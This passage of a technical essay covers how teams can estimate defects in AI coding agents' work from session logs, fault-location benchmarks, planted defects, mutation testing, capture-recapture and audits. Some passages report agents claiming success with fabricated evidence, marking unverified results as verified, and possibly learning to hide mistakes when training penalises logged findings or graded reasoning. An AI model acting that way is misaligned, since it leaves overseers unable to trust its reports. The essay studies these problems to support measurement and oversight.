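Even a genuine human approval can mislead if nobody says what it covers. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two changes on the condition that a fix would follow, and GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged before anyone had made the fix. Manji recommends requesting changes in such cases, because text attached to an approval doesn't affect whether it counts. A reviewer could also add a sentence about what they checked, such as "I compared the prices with the annual contracts but didn't read the retry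 code."

These four items take up much less space than a transcript, so a team could keep them as long as it uses the code and delete the rest after a month. They may still contain secrets. If the first draft included the access key to the payment service, the snapshot would keep it, so the team should replace the key and limit who can open the snapshots.

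## How error measures can be rebuilt from logs

A session log contains failed tests, warnings, edits and mistyped commands, but no count of errors. Several entries may concern the same defect, and others may concern none, so a team has to sort them before it can count the defects in the agent's first draft. A program or a language model can do most of the sorting if a person checks a sample of the results.

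### Sorting the log of the billing function

The table shows an invented, shortened log of the billing example, in the version where a critic warns about the retry error.

| Entry | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs its half-written function, which stops at a misspelled name. The agent corrects the spelling. |
| 2 | The agent finishes the function and runs all the tests. The software saves version 1. |
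| 3 | The test for the $45 bill fails with $46. |
| 4 | The critic reports that the function counts the day of the switch twice. |
| 5 | The critic reports that a retry may charge a customer twice. |
| 6 | The critic reports that the function crashes for customers who have no plan. |
| 7 | The agent edits the day count (version 2). The test fails with $43. |
| 8 | The agent mistypes the name of the test file, and the command fails. |
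| 9 | The agent edits the day count again (version 3). The test passes. |
| 10 | The agent dismisses the retry warning, because it assumes that the payment service ignores duplicates. |
| 11 | The agent dismisses the warning about customers with no plan, because the calling program filters them out. |
| 12 | The agent opens the pull request. |

A program that counted every failure and warning would report seven problems (entries 1 and 3 to 8). The following procedure gives a more useful count.

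1. Mark the first complete draft. Here it is version 1, which the software saved when the agent first ran all the tests. The misspelled name in entry 1 doesn't count, because the agent corrected it before then.
2. List every critic finding, failed test and edit after that point.
3. Link each finding to the edit that dealt with it, and look for a test result that confirms the repair. The agent's own statement isn't enough. Entries 3 and 4 led to the edits in entries 7 and 9, and the passing test confirms the second edit.
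4. Merge duplicates. Entries 3 and 4 are two findings about one defect. The $43 bill in entry 7 comes from a new defect, because the first repair left the day of the switch out of both plans.
5. Set aside false findings and harmless trial and error. The mistyped file name in entry 8 has nothing to do with the code. The warning in entry 6 is false if the calling program really does filter out these customers, which a reader can check. The retry warning stays open, because the agent never looked up how the payment service treats duplicates.
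6. Classify each defect by type and severity. The day-count error is a logic error that costs a customer one dollar. The retry error, if the warning is right, is a serious fault in how the function handles an outside service.
7. Check a sample by hand.

The seven apparent problems amount to one confirmed defect in the first draft, one open warning, one false finding and one defect that a repair introduced. The contract error is missing because neither the agent nor the critic noticed it, but the team can add it when the reviewer comments on the pull request.

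The hand check can also correct the totals. Suppose a month of logs contains 400 distinct findings that agents acted on and 100 that they dismissed. A person checks 50 of each and judges that 45 of the first group and 15 of the second concern real defects. Applying those rates to the full groups gives an estimate of 360 plus 30, or 390 real defects, with a margin of error of about 35. The person should also read a few sessions in which the program found nothing, in case it missed any findings.

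### What the sorted log can measure

The table gives the resulting measures for the billing function after the customers have complained, when the team knows about all three defects in the first draft.

| Measure | Definition | Billing example | Lost signal it restores | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-draft error rate | Known defects in first complete drafts ÷ changes | 3 | Quality of first drafts | Partly: it is a minimum, and it rises when checking improves |
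| Internal catch rate among known defects | Known first-draft defects that internal review found ÷ all known first-draft defects | 2 of 3 | Whether internal review works | Partly: it is usually too high, because unknown defects are missing from the total |
| Share of findings dismissed | Dismissed findings ÷ distinct findings | 2 of 4 | Disagreements between agent and critic | Well, if the log includes the critic's messages, though someone must still judge who was right |
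| Repair rounds | Cycles of editing and checking again before submission | 2 | How difficult the change was | Well, because a program can count them |
| Repairs that introduced new defects | Such repairs ÷ all repairs | 1 of 2 | Code that is easy to break | Partly: a later check has to expose the new defect |
| Defects by type and severity | Count in each category | 1 minor, 2 serious | Repeated mistakes and near misses | Well for defects that someone found, though severity is a judgement |

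The catch rate counts every defect that internal review found, including any the agent did not repair. In the example, internal review found two of the three defects, but the agent repaired only one of them and left the other, the retry error, in the code. A team should report both the number found and the number repaired, because customers benefit only from the repairs.

On the day of the merge, the team had confirmed only the day-count and contract errors, so the catch rate was one of two. It rose to two of three after customers confirmed the critic's warning about the retry. Without that warning, the same defect would have lowered the rate to one of three. The catch rate is therefore provisional while more defects can still be found, and defects that every check missed can't be identified from the log.

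A better critic will make first drafts look worse, much as Anthropic's automated reviewer made its engineers' code look worse. To compare two coding models fairly, a team can run the same critic and tests on saved first drafts from both.

None of these measures restores what reviewers used to learn by finding errors themselves, but a monthly list of errors by type can show repeated mistakes to anyone who reads it.

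### How accurately people and models find the faulty step

Matching a failed test to the edit that fixed it is fairly mechanical. Finding a mistake that no test or critic flagged is harder, and most benchmarks for reading agent logs measure this harder task.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs in which people marked the first mistake. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the mistake was. This is fairly good agreement, though annotators can still agree on a wrong answer.

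Six AI models did much worse when they had to name the first mistake in failed runs.

| Type of task | Failed runs | Best result for the exact step | Best result within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Command-line work | 541 | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 54.2% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) |
| Science | 38 | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) | 84.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B) |

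Mistakes were easiest to locate in the science runs, probably because those runs averaged only 10 steps, while the others averaged about 30. Locating a mistake to within three steps is often good enough for a team, because a person can read the seven steps in that range in a few minutes. The study tested no model more recent than GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model on such labels, and it located mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models.

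Models also differ in how they classify errors. When two models sorted the mistakes into 10 broad families, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66, but it fell to 0.30 for the 88 narrow categories within those families. Broad types such as "logic" and "security" are therefore safer to use in the sixth step of the procedure.

Other benchmarks have similar results for short runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 126 failed runs from the public Who&When collection. The best method identified the faulty step in 45.2 percent of them, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing.

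Some benchmarks plant errors in agent runs, so the location of each error is known without anyone reading the logs. But a planted error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* with a simple classifier that looked at the words in each step separately. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 percent.

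In those runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the answer key scored nearly 100 percent. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the same models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had apparently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped.

On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a similar word classifier found 65.7 percent of the planted errors but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. The two sets of errors come from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a team that wants a model to read its logs should test it on mistakes its own agents have made.

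### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Some errors enter a run long before the first complete draft. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced where errors entered and whether anything in the log contradicted those errors. It covered 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Most runs came from Who&When, where agents answer research questions, and seven came from a second collection that includes programming.

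Claude read each log in full and filled in a 38-field form. The form covered where the earliest fault leading to the failure entered, how it spread, whether any evidence contradicted it, who noticed it, and what they did about it.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through, and the final failure typically came after another two thirds of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42 percent of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never run.

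In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), an agent had the evidence but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

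An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error completely. Agents usually made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

A team could check the log for evidence that the agent had but didn't use when it made the contract error. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened a file about fixed annual prices and then used the list price. A critic that compares the code with everything the agent has read might have caught the error. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer of this kind could have caught 74 percent of the failures, although they didn't test one. If the agent never saw the annual prices, the critic couldn't compare the code with them.

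No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, which is the study's main weakness. The researchers did compare them with existing human labels of the step that decided the failure in each of the 88 Who&When runs. The two labels were within one step of each other in 59 percent of runs. Claude's label was earlier in 37 runs, as expected if it marks where an error began, and later in 11.

Human labels can be wrong too. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs with hand-built agent teams, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures. Anyone sorting logs should therefore check for crashes in the surrounding software before counting an agent's mistakes.

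### Known failures and unknown errors

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so Claude was looking for an error that was known to exist. A team with a month of merged changes doesn't know which ones contain errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain an unknown error and, as in the study, 72 percent of their logs include evidence against it. A search for such evidence would flag 36 of those changes. If 20 percent of the logs for the 950 sound changes include something that looks similar, the search would also flag 190 sound changes. Only 16 percent of the 226 flagged changes would contain an error. The 20 percent is invented, and the real figure can't be calculated from the study because it included no successful runs.

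Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,794 coding-agent runs, using a model to draft the labels and people to check them. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

Models also struggle to tell failed runs from correct ones when they don't know the outcome. On the software tasks in TRAVERSE, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the failed runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer of the correct runs, about 17 percent, but only 32 percent of the failed ones.

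In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run was already unrecoverable. Of the runs it judged unrecoverable, 82 percent were, but it recognised at most 28.8 percent of all unrecoverable runs. When it had the task's name but not its requirements, it recognised 18.2 percent. A model that sorts logs should therefore have the full task description.

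Reading logs can therefore help a team decide where to look, but none of these studies shows that it can reliably find errors nobody suspected. TRAVERSE counts a run as "correct" if the annotators found no mistake, so these runs may still contain mistakes the annotators missed.

### When programmers logged their own defects

Human programmers tried keeping a similar record in the 1990s. Watts Humphrey introduced the Personal Software Process (PSP) in a 1995 book. Programmers who follow it measure their own work and use the results to change their methods. PSP's two main goals are fewer defects and better estimates, according to *The personal software process* (Johnson and Disney, 1998).

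*Personal Quality Management*, a Methods & Tools article by a programmer who uses the Personal Software Process (PSP), describes how programmers keep a defect log. They record every defect that escapes the phase of work in which they made it, along with its type and the phases in which they introduced and removed it. They don't log mistakes they correct while still writing the code.

That article's author found fewer than 30 percent of defects by rereading code before learning the PSP's methods, and more than 75 percent afterward. A personal defect history helped because it showed which mistakes to look for. This is one person's experience, but *Quality Is Free: Personal Reviews Improve Quality at No Cost* (2016), a study of data from PSP courses, supports it. The study concludes that programmers who review their own work before testing improve its quality at no net cost. Testers can then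 concentrate on harder defects, which make up a larger share of those that remain. Internal review by agents changes the mix of defects in the same way.

Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg (1997) taught the PSP in Germany and also found that it had measurable benefits. But they had trouble keeping students motivated and focused on the general ideas instead of the details.

Keeping such records by hand also leads to mistakes. Johnson and Disney, in *A Critical Analysis of PSP Data Quality*, found that about 5 percent of the data they examined was incorrect. Even a few missing entries can distort a catch rate. Suppose a programmer introduces ten defects, finds seven in a personal review and three in testing, and forgets to log two of those three. The log then shows seven of eight defects caught in review, or 88 percent, when the true figure is 70 percent.

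Agent logs largely avoid this problem because the software records each test and edit as it happens. A second reader can also go back to the original events and reconsider a doubtful classification, whereas a PSP log has only what the programmer wrote down. With both kinds of record, somebody still has to judge what counts as a defect.

### What changes when the counts become targets

Fagan's rule against judging programmers by their inspection results makes sense for agents too. If a manager demands fewer first-draft defects, the team can meet the target by using a critic that finds fewer of them, or by telling the agent to repair its work before the software saves the first draft.

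If training penalises every logged finding, the agent may learn to write better first drafts, as its developer intended. It may also learn to describe a repair as a simplification, or to avoid asking for a critique. A bonus for every finding could instead encourage a critic to report trivial problems, or an agent to leave easy errors in the draft to find later.

The closest evidence concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI discovered that the programs that assigned rewards had accidentally been able to read this reasoning while several models were being trained. It found no measurable harm. Access to the reasoning barely changed the rewards, and the reasoning stayed about as useful for detecting bad behaviour. OpenAI also ran further experiments, most of them with more affected samples than the accidents, and the properties of the reasoning it tested didn't change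 substantially.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and "RL" is reinforcement learning.) But Redwood pointed out that a rare kind of statement could disappear without affecting the averages. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected runs and received a lower reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal. An agent's admission that it ignored a serious warning could be just as rare.

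Redwood Research adds that rewarding a model for its outputs alone can also change its reasoning. A developer who penalised only the list of findings might therefore make the reasoning less informative too. OpenAI's results are only mildly reassuring, because a deliberate penalty would probably have a stronger effect than merely giving a program access to the reasoning.

Agents sometimes write false accounts even when nobody is counting their findings. In 26 percent of the failed coding runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent claimed success using fabricated evidence. This usually began at or after the point where the run could no longer succeed.

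Developers can also use error labels in training without penalising the agent for having a record of errors. *ROSS* (AllSpark, 2026) describes a method that keeps the whole log of a successful run, including the mistakes, but trains the model to imitate only the parts that a reviewing model judged correct and useful. One model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.2 to 68.4 percent.

In one of AllSpark's examples, an earlier version of a model corrected its answer from 1,024 to 1,007 after accounting for a condition it had missed, while a later version stopped at 1,024. AllSpark's method can teach the model to make such corrections again. AllSpark measured whether the model solved more tasks, not whether it still recorded its mistakes. Because the method doesn't train the model to imitate abandoned attempts, future logs might contain fewer of them.

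A critic's reward needs similar care. Rahman and colleagues considered rewarding their critic, a model that reads logs, with the average of two rates: the share of correct steps it approved and the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that approved everything would score 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 50 percent. They multiplied the two rates instead, which gives that model zero. This works because people had already labelled the steps, so the reward depends on whether the model is right, rather than how many problems it reports.

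A team can check whether a target or a new model has changed what its agents write down by having a person review a random sample of saved first drafts each month without seeing the log. If the logged findings fall but the reviewer finds as many defects as before, the agents are probably making as many errors but recording fewer of them.

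## How to estimate the errors that no record shows

Logs and pull requests record only the defects that an agent, a tool or a person noticed. To estimate the others, a team has to produce new evidence. It can plant defects and count how many the reviewers find, compare the findings of two reviewers who work separately, audit a random sample of changes in depth, or compare the code before and after internal review.

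Waiting for customers to find the defects is less work, but it can take years. *PROBE* (2026) tracks bugs that existed in 20 software projects on a fixed date. Maintainers have fixed 2,457 of them so far. From the rate of fixes, the paper estimates that this number will reach 5,200 to 5,900 within five years, so most of these bugs aren't yet in any list of fixes.

The table shows what each method can estimate in the two-stage model, where *N* is the number of defects in first drafts, *s* is the share that internal review removes, *h* is the share of the rest that external review finds, and *E* is the number that escape.

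| Method | What it can estimate | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | *s*, *h* or both, depending on where the team plants them | Planted defects are as hard to find as real ones |
| Two separate reviewers | *N* if they read first drafts, *E* if they read merged code | The reviewers' blind spots are unrelated |
| Random deep audits | *E* | The team knows what share of defects the audit finds |
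| Comparison of first and final drafts | *s* | Reviewers find the same share of defects in both |
| Internal review switched off at random | The effect of internal review on *E*; with audits, also *N*, *s* and *h* | The tasks in the trial resemble the others |

### Planting known defects

Suppose a team plants 20 defects in some code, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 real ones. The reviewers caught 40 percent of the planted defects. If they catch real defects at the same rate, the code had about 30 real defects, and 18 remain. In general, if reviewers find *k* of *K* planted defects and *n* real ones, the estimated number of real defects is

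*n* × *K* / *k*

Twenty planted defects allow only a rough estimate. With 8 of 20 found, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 22 to 61 percent, which would put the number of real defects between about 20 and 55.

If a team plants the defects in the agent's first draft, before the critic reads it, the share that disappears before submission estimates *s*, and the share of the remaining defects that external reviewers find estimates *h*. Planting them just before external review gives an estimate of *h* only.

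The method dates from 1972. Its main weakness is that reviewers may not find planted and real defects at the same rate. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, cite a 1984 argument that planted defects are much easier to find. If reviewers find 40 percent of the planted defects but only 20 percent of the real ones, the 12 real defects they found imply a total of 60, not the 30 that the method estimates. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites evidence that such estimates have worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for hard ones. It also warns that people who plant errors have preconceptions about what errors look like.

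Past defects are better to plant than invented ones. The billing company could copy its own retry error into another function that calls an outside service. It should also calculate a separate catch rate for each type of defect, because a reviewer that catches one type well can miss another entirely. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws in the reference set but none of the cases of insecure transport. The security company Snyk built that set from its own scanner's findings, so these figures measure agreement with Snyk's product. Still, a team that planted only SQL injections would badly overestimate such a reviewer's overall catch rate.

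The number of defects in a file also affects the share that a model finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 found 94 percent of vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but 46 percent in files that had nine. The drop may be smaller for newer models, but planting one defect per change avoids the problem.

Reviewing the same planted defect several times adds less information than it seems to. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, Kwon (2026) tested AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One set-up found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. If the attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But a set-up usually found a given defect in all three attempts or in none. After allowing for this, Kwon no longer considered the difference statistically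 significant. Adding cases would have helped more than repeating the same ones.

Planted defects must also stay out of production. *Open-source Defect Injection Benchmark Testbed for the Evaluation of Testing* (2020) describes a system that puts them in a separate copy of a program, runs the copy in a test environment and logs when a test triggers each one. Testing human reviewers is harder, because they may read more carefully if they know that a change is part of an exercise. A team could open an ordinary-looking pull request from a branch that its software blocks from merging, keep a list of every planted defect, and tell the reviewer as soon as the review is over. Reviewers should know that the team occasionally does this. Most of the time goes into preparing realistic defects and reviewing changes that nobody will use.

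### Industrial experience with artificial defects

Large companies already plant millions of defects in their code to check their tests, a practice called mutation testing. A program makes a small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a statement, and then runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has exposed a gap in the tests.

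*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google makes mutants during code review. The system alters only changed lines that existing tests execute, and it makes at most one mutant per line. Each mutant exists only in a temporary copy of the code. The system shows the code's author and reviewers some of the mutants that survived, so the author can add tests for them. More than 24,000 developers have used it.

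Google's developers initially judged 85 percent of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. One such mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which no sensible test would check. The developers' feedback over six years helped Petrović and colleagues raise the share of productive mutants from 15 to 89 percent. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes how Facebook tried to avoid some of this manual work by learning semi-automatically which kinds of mutant were worth making.

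Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. Counting them as missed defects makes the catch rate too low and the estimate of real defects too high. Language models can help to remove them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated 9,095 mutants for Meta's Android apps, along with 571 tests to catch faults that the existing tests missed. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73 percent of the tests they were offered. The system's detector identified 47 percent of the mutants that behaved like the original, and 96 percent with simple preprocessing.

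The best evidence on whether mutants resemble real defects comes from *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021). Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed and mutated the code from before and after each fix. For 70 percent of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but failed the test that came with the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier and written a test for it would probably have caught the bug.

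Petrović and colleagues then read 50 of the remaining bugs. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional type of mutant might have helped. In the other 23, no obvious mutant existed, for example because the fault was in a configuration or a higher-level specification. They conclude that mutation testing can help show whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the correct one.

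The day-count error could easily be a mutant, since one wrong comparison would cause it, but the contract error couldn't, because the code correctly implements the wrong price rule. A catch rate based on mutants is therefore weak evidence of how often misread intent is caught. It also measures the tests, not the people who review the code. Google uses surviving mutants to improve its tests, not to estimate how many real defects remain.

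### Two reviewers who work separately

A team can also estimate what reviewers missed without planting anything. Suppose two people review the same code separately. One finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the defects the first had found. If that reviewer catches half of all defects, the code has 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different defects, and capture-recapture estimates that about 5 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. Researchers have applied it to software inspections since 1992, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

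Both reviewers must see the same version of the code. A team therefore can't use internal and external review as the two reviewers, because the agent fixes the errors it finds before anyone else looks, so the two lists would have almost nothing in common. The team can estimate *E* by having two reviewers read the merged code, and *N* by having two read saved first drafts.

The formula assumes that a defect one reviewer finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is false when some defects are hard for both. In the earlier example, there are 80 easy and 20 hard defects, and a reviewer finds 70 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. Two such reviewers each find 60 defects, 40 of which both find. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 40, or 90 defects, when there are 100. That total is only 10 percent too low, but the reviewers have found 80 defects between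 them, so the team would expect 10 to remain when there are 20.

The estimate can be much worse when the two reviewers are AI models. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula gives a total of about 102 errors. Since the models found 85 between them, a team would conclude that about 17 remained, when 65 did.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated the problem in 48 settings, with 1,000 inspections in each. Every document had 30 defects. They recommend a version of the formula by Chapman, which still gives an answer when the reviewers have no findings in common. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* defects and share *m*, the estimate is

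(*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the example above, this gives 29.5. The table shows the results for two reviewers who each have a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Median estimate of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 30 | 8 |

If 20 of the 30 defects are hard to find, the reviewers typically find about 12 in total. The team would think only 2 remained, when 18 actually remained.

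Experiments with real documents also produced low estimates. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. They tested six versions of the method on every possible team of two to six inspectors. Most versions underestimated the number of defects, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The version they eventually recommended, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates 27 percent too low with three inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and propose a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

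A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a team accepts a review only if reviewers find at least 57 percent of the defects, and the reviewers have found 20 of 30. An estimate of 24 total defects is too low, but the team would accept the review with either total. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using Chapman's formula to decide whether to repeat a review led to better decisions than never repeating one. A team can also treat the estimate as a minimum. If a formula that tends to underestimate still gives a high estimate of the remaining defects, the code needs another review.

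The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for billing mistakes, their lists will barely overlap, which inflates the estimate. False findings inflate it too. If each reviewer in the first example adds five false alarms that the other doesn't share, the estimate rises from 30 to 50 (25 × 20 / 10). Somebody therefore has to check every finding and decide which ones match, in addition to the work of a second review.

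Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much the choice of the second source matters. The study used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from incomplete agent logs. When the estimate relied on two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95 percent interval included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of evidence, the final state of the system, a similar method's interval included the true number in 269 of the 277. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and if all of them are counted as failures, the second method's success rate is still 90 percent.

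Theodoro also simulated logs that were somewhat more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals barely widened, but they included the true number only 19 percent of the time. Nothing in the output showed that the estimate had failed. The simulation dealt with missing actions in one test system rather than defects in code, but reviewers with shared blind spots would cause the same kind of error. A team would do better to pair a model that reads the code with a person who tests it than to use two similar models.

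### Auditing a random sample

A team can estimate escaped defects more directly by auditing a random sample of merged changes. Someone examines each change far more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer would, for example by testing it against a simulated payment service that responds slowly.

Suppose an audit of 100 changes finds no serious defect. If a share *p* of all changes had one, the chance of picking 100 without any would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent, so the team can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of its changes have a serious defect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, credits the statistician Hanley with the general rule that when nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month could still be merging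 up to about 30 with a serious defect.

The rule assumes that the audit would find every such defect. If it finds only a share *a*, the upper limit becomes

3 / (*n* × *a*)

The limit is 6 percent if the audit finds half of the serious defects, and 10 percent if it finds 30 percent of them, the median for inspections in the survey mentioned earlier. The team can estimate *a* by planting defects in copies of some of the changes. If the auditor finds 16 of 20 planted defects, *a* is about 80 percent and the limit is just under 4 percent. But *a* could plausibly be as low as 58 percent, which would put the limit above 5 percent.

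The changes must also be reasonably independent. Kwon found no errors in 178 claims by one of the AI reviewers but didn't treat the rule's result as a true upper limit, partly because the claims came from repeated reviews of the same eight cases. Likewise, a team learns little about its other code from 100 changes to one billing feature.

An audit of merged changes can estimate how many defects both internal and external review missed, which even a perfect session log can't show. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes in a month. The log shows that internal review removed 20 defects, and the pull requests show that external review found 18 more. The team then audits 100 merged changes with a method that catches about 80 percent of defects, and finds 5. This suggests that about 62 defects escaped across all 1,000 changes (5 / 0.8 × 10). On that estimate, the first drafts had about 100 defects.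 Internal review removed 20 percent of them, and external review found less than a quarter of the rest.

The audit produced only five findings, so the number of escaped defects could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to almost 150. The log and the pull requests alone couldn't rule out that only 12 defects escaped, but the audit makes that unlikely.

A team that worries most about payments can audit a larger share of payment changes, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes involve payments, and the team audits 50 of these and 50 of the other 900. It finds serious defects in 5 of the audited payment changes and 1 of the other audited changes. The team would then estimate that 10 payment changes and 18 others have serious defects, or 2.8 percent of the total. Without weighting, it would have reported 6 percent.

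When defects are rare, measuring their rate takes many audits. To lower the limit from 3 to 1 percent, a team needs about 300 audits without a serious finding, or 900 hours at three hours each. Auditors will also disagree about what counts as a defect. In *PROBE*, researchers checked 100 of the reference bugs by hand and rejected 12 as incorrect. An AI agent rejected 17 from the same sample, and only 6 bugs were on both lists. A written definition of "serious" and a second opinion on each finding would make audit results easier to compare from month to month.

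### Comparing first and final drafts

To measure how many defects internal review removes, a team can save the first and final drafts of a random sample of changes and have people review both. No reviewer should see both drafts of the same change or know which one they have, and the team should remove the agent's description of the change, which might reveal the answer. If the reviewers find 60 defects in the first drafts and 15 in the final ones, internal review appears to have removed 75 percent.

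This works even if the reviewers miss some defects, as long as they find the same share in both versions. They will probably find a smaller share in the final version, because internal review leaves mostly hard defects. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard defects, internal review removes 74 percent of the total. Reviewers who find 70 percent of the easy defects and 20 percent of the hard ones would find 60 in the first drafts and about 9 in the final versions, which suggests that internal review removed 85 percent. Calculating the removal rate separately for easy and hard defects gives the correct figures, 90 percent and 10 percent.

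Comparing two versions from the same session also removes a lot of chance variation. Kwon ran two versions of an AI review that used identical prompts in the first round. In that round, one version found 15 of 24 planted defects and the other found 20. A second round added three findings to the first version and two to the other, and lost none. The five-defect gap between the identical first rounds was larger than either gain from the second round. A team that compared one group of sessions with another could easily mistake such variation for an effect of internal review.

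Luo and colleagues used this design on benchmark tasks, replaying agents' sessions up to the first complete solution, with hidden tests in place of human reviewers. At Google, Petrović and colleagues counted the surviving mutants in each change when human developers first sent it for review and again when they submitted the approved version. The median fell from one to zero. That comparison covers external review and test quality, but it shows that a large company can save and compare two versions of a change as part of its normal work.

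The main drawback is that reviewers spend time reading first drafts that nobody merges. The comparison also can't show whether reviewers become less careful when they know that an agent has already checked its work, because these reviewers don't know which version they have.

### Switching internal review off at random

To learn how internal review affects the reviewers as well, a team can switch it off for a random half of its low-risk tasks. The software should choose the group only after someone has assigned the task, so that nobody can steer difficult work into one group. If possible, the team should hide the group from the agent, which might check its draft more carefully when it expects no critic.

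Random assignment gives both groups similar first drafts on average. If the team also audits the merged code, it can estimate what share of defects each of the two stages catches. Suppose each group has the same number of tasks. Without internal review, reviewers find 60 defects and the audits suggest that 40 escape, so the first drafts in each group had about 100. With internal review, reviewers find 18 and the audits suggest that 62 escape, so 80 defects reached the reviewers and internal review removed about 20 percent. The reviewers' catch rate fell from 60 to 22.5 percent, and internal review made the merged code worse, leaving 62 defects in it instead of 40.

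Without the audits, the team would know only that visible findings had fallen from 60 to 18. It could count incidents instead, but incidents on low-risk tasks may be too rare to show a difference.

The trial has to be fairly large. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent in the share of changes with a serious defect takes about 430 changes in each group, by the formula given earlier for failure rates, even if the audits find every defect. The team needs more if the audits miss some, or if many changes come from the same few projects. The result may not apply to payment code, which the team would presumably leave out of the trial.

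A team that doesn't want to give up a layer of protection can postpone internal review for one group of pull requests instead of skipping it. The critic would check this group after the human reviewer had finished but before the merge, and would check the other group before human review as usual. From the postponed group, the team would learn what people find in unrepaired drafts and, from the critic's later findings, some of what they miss. The critic and a human would still check all the code before customers got it, though the human would have to look again at anything the agent changed after the first human review.
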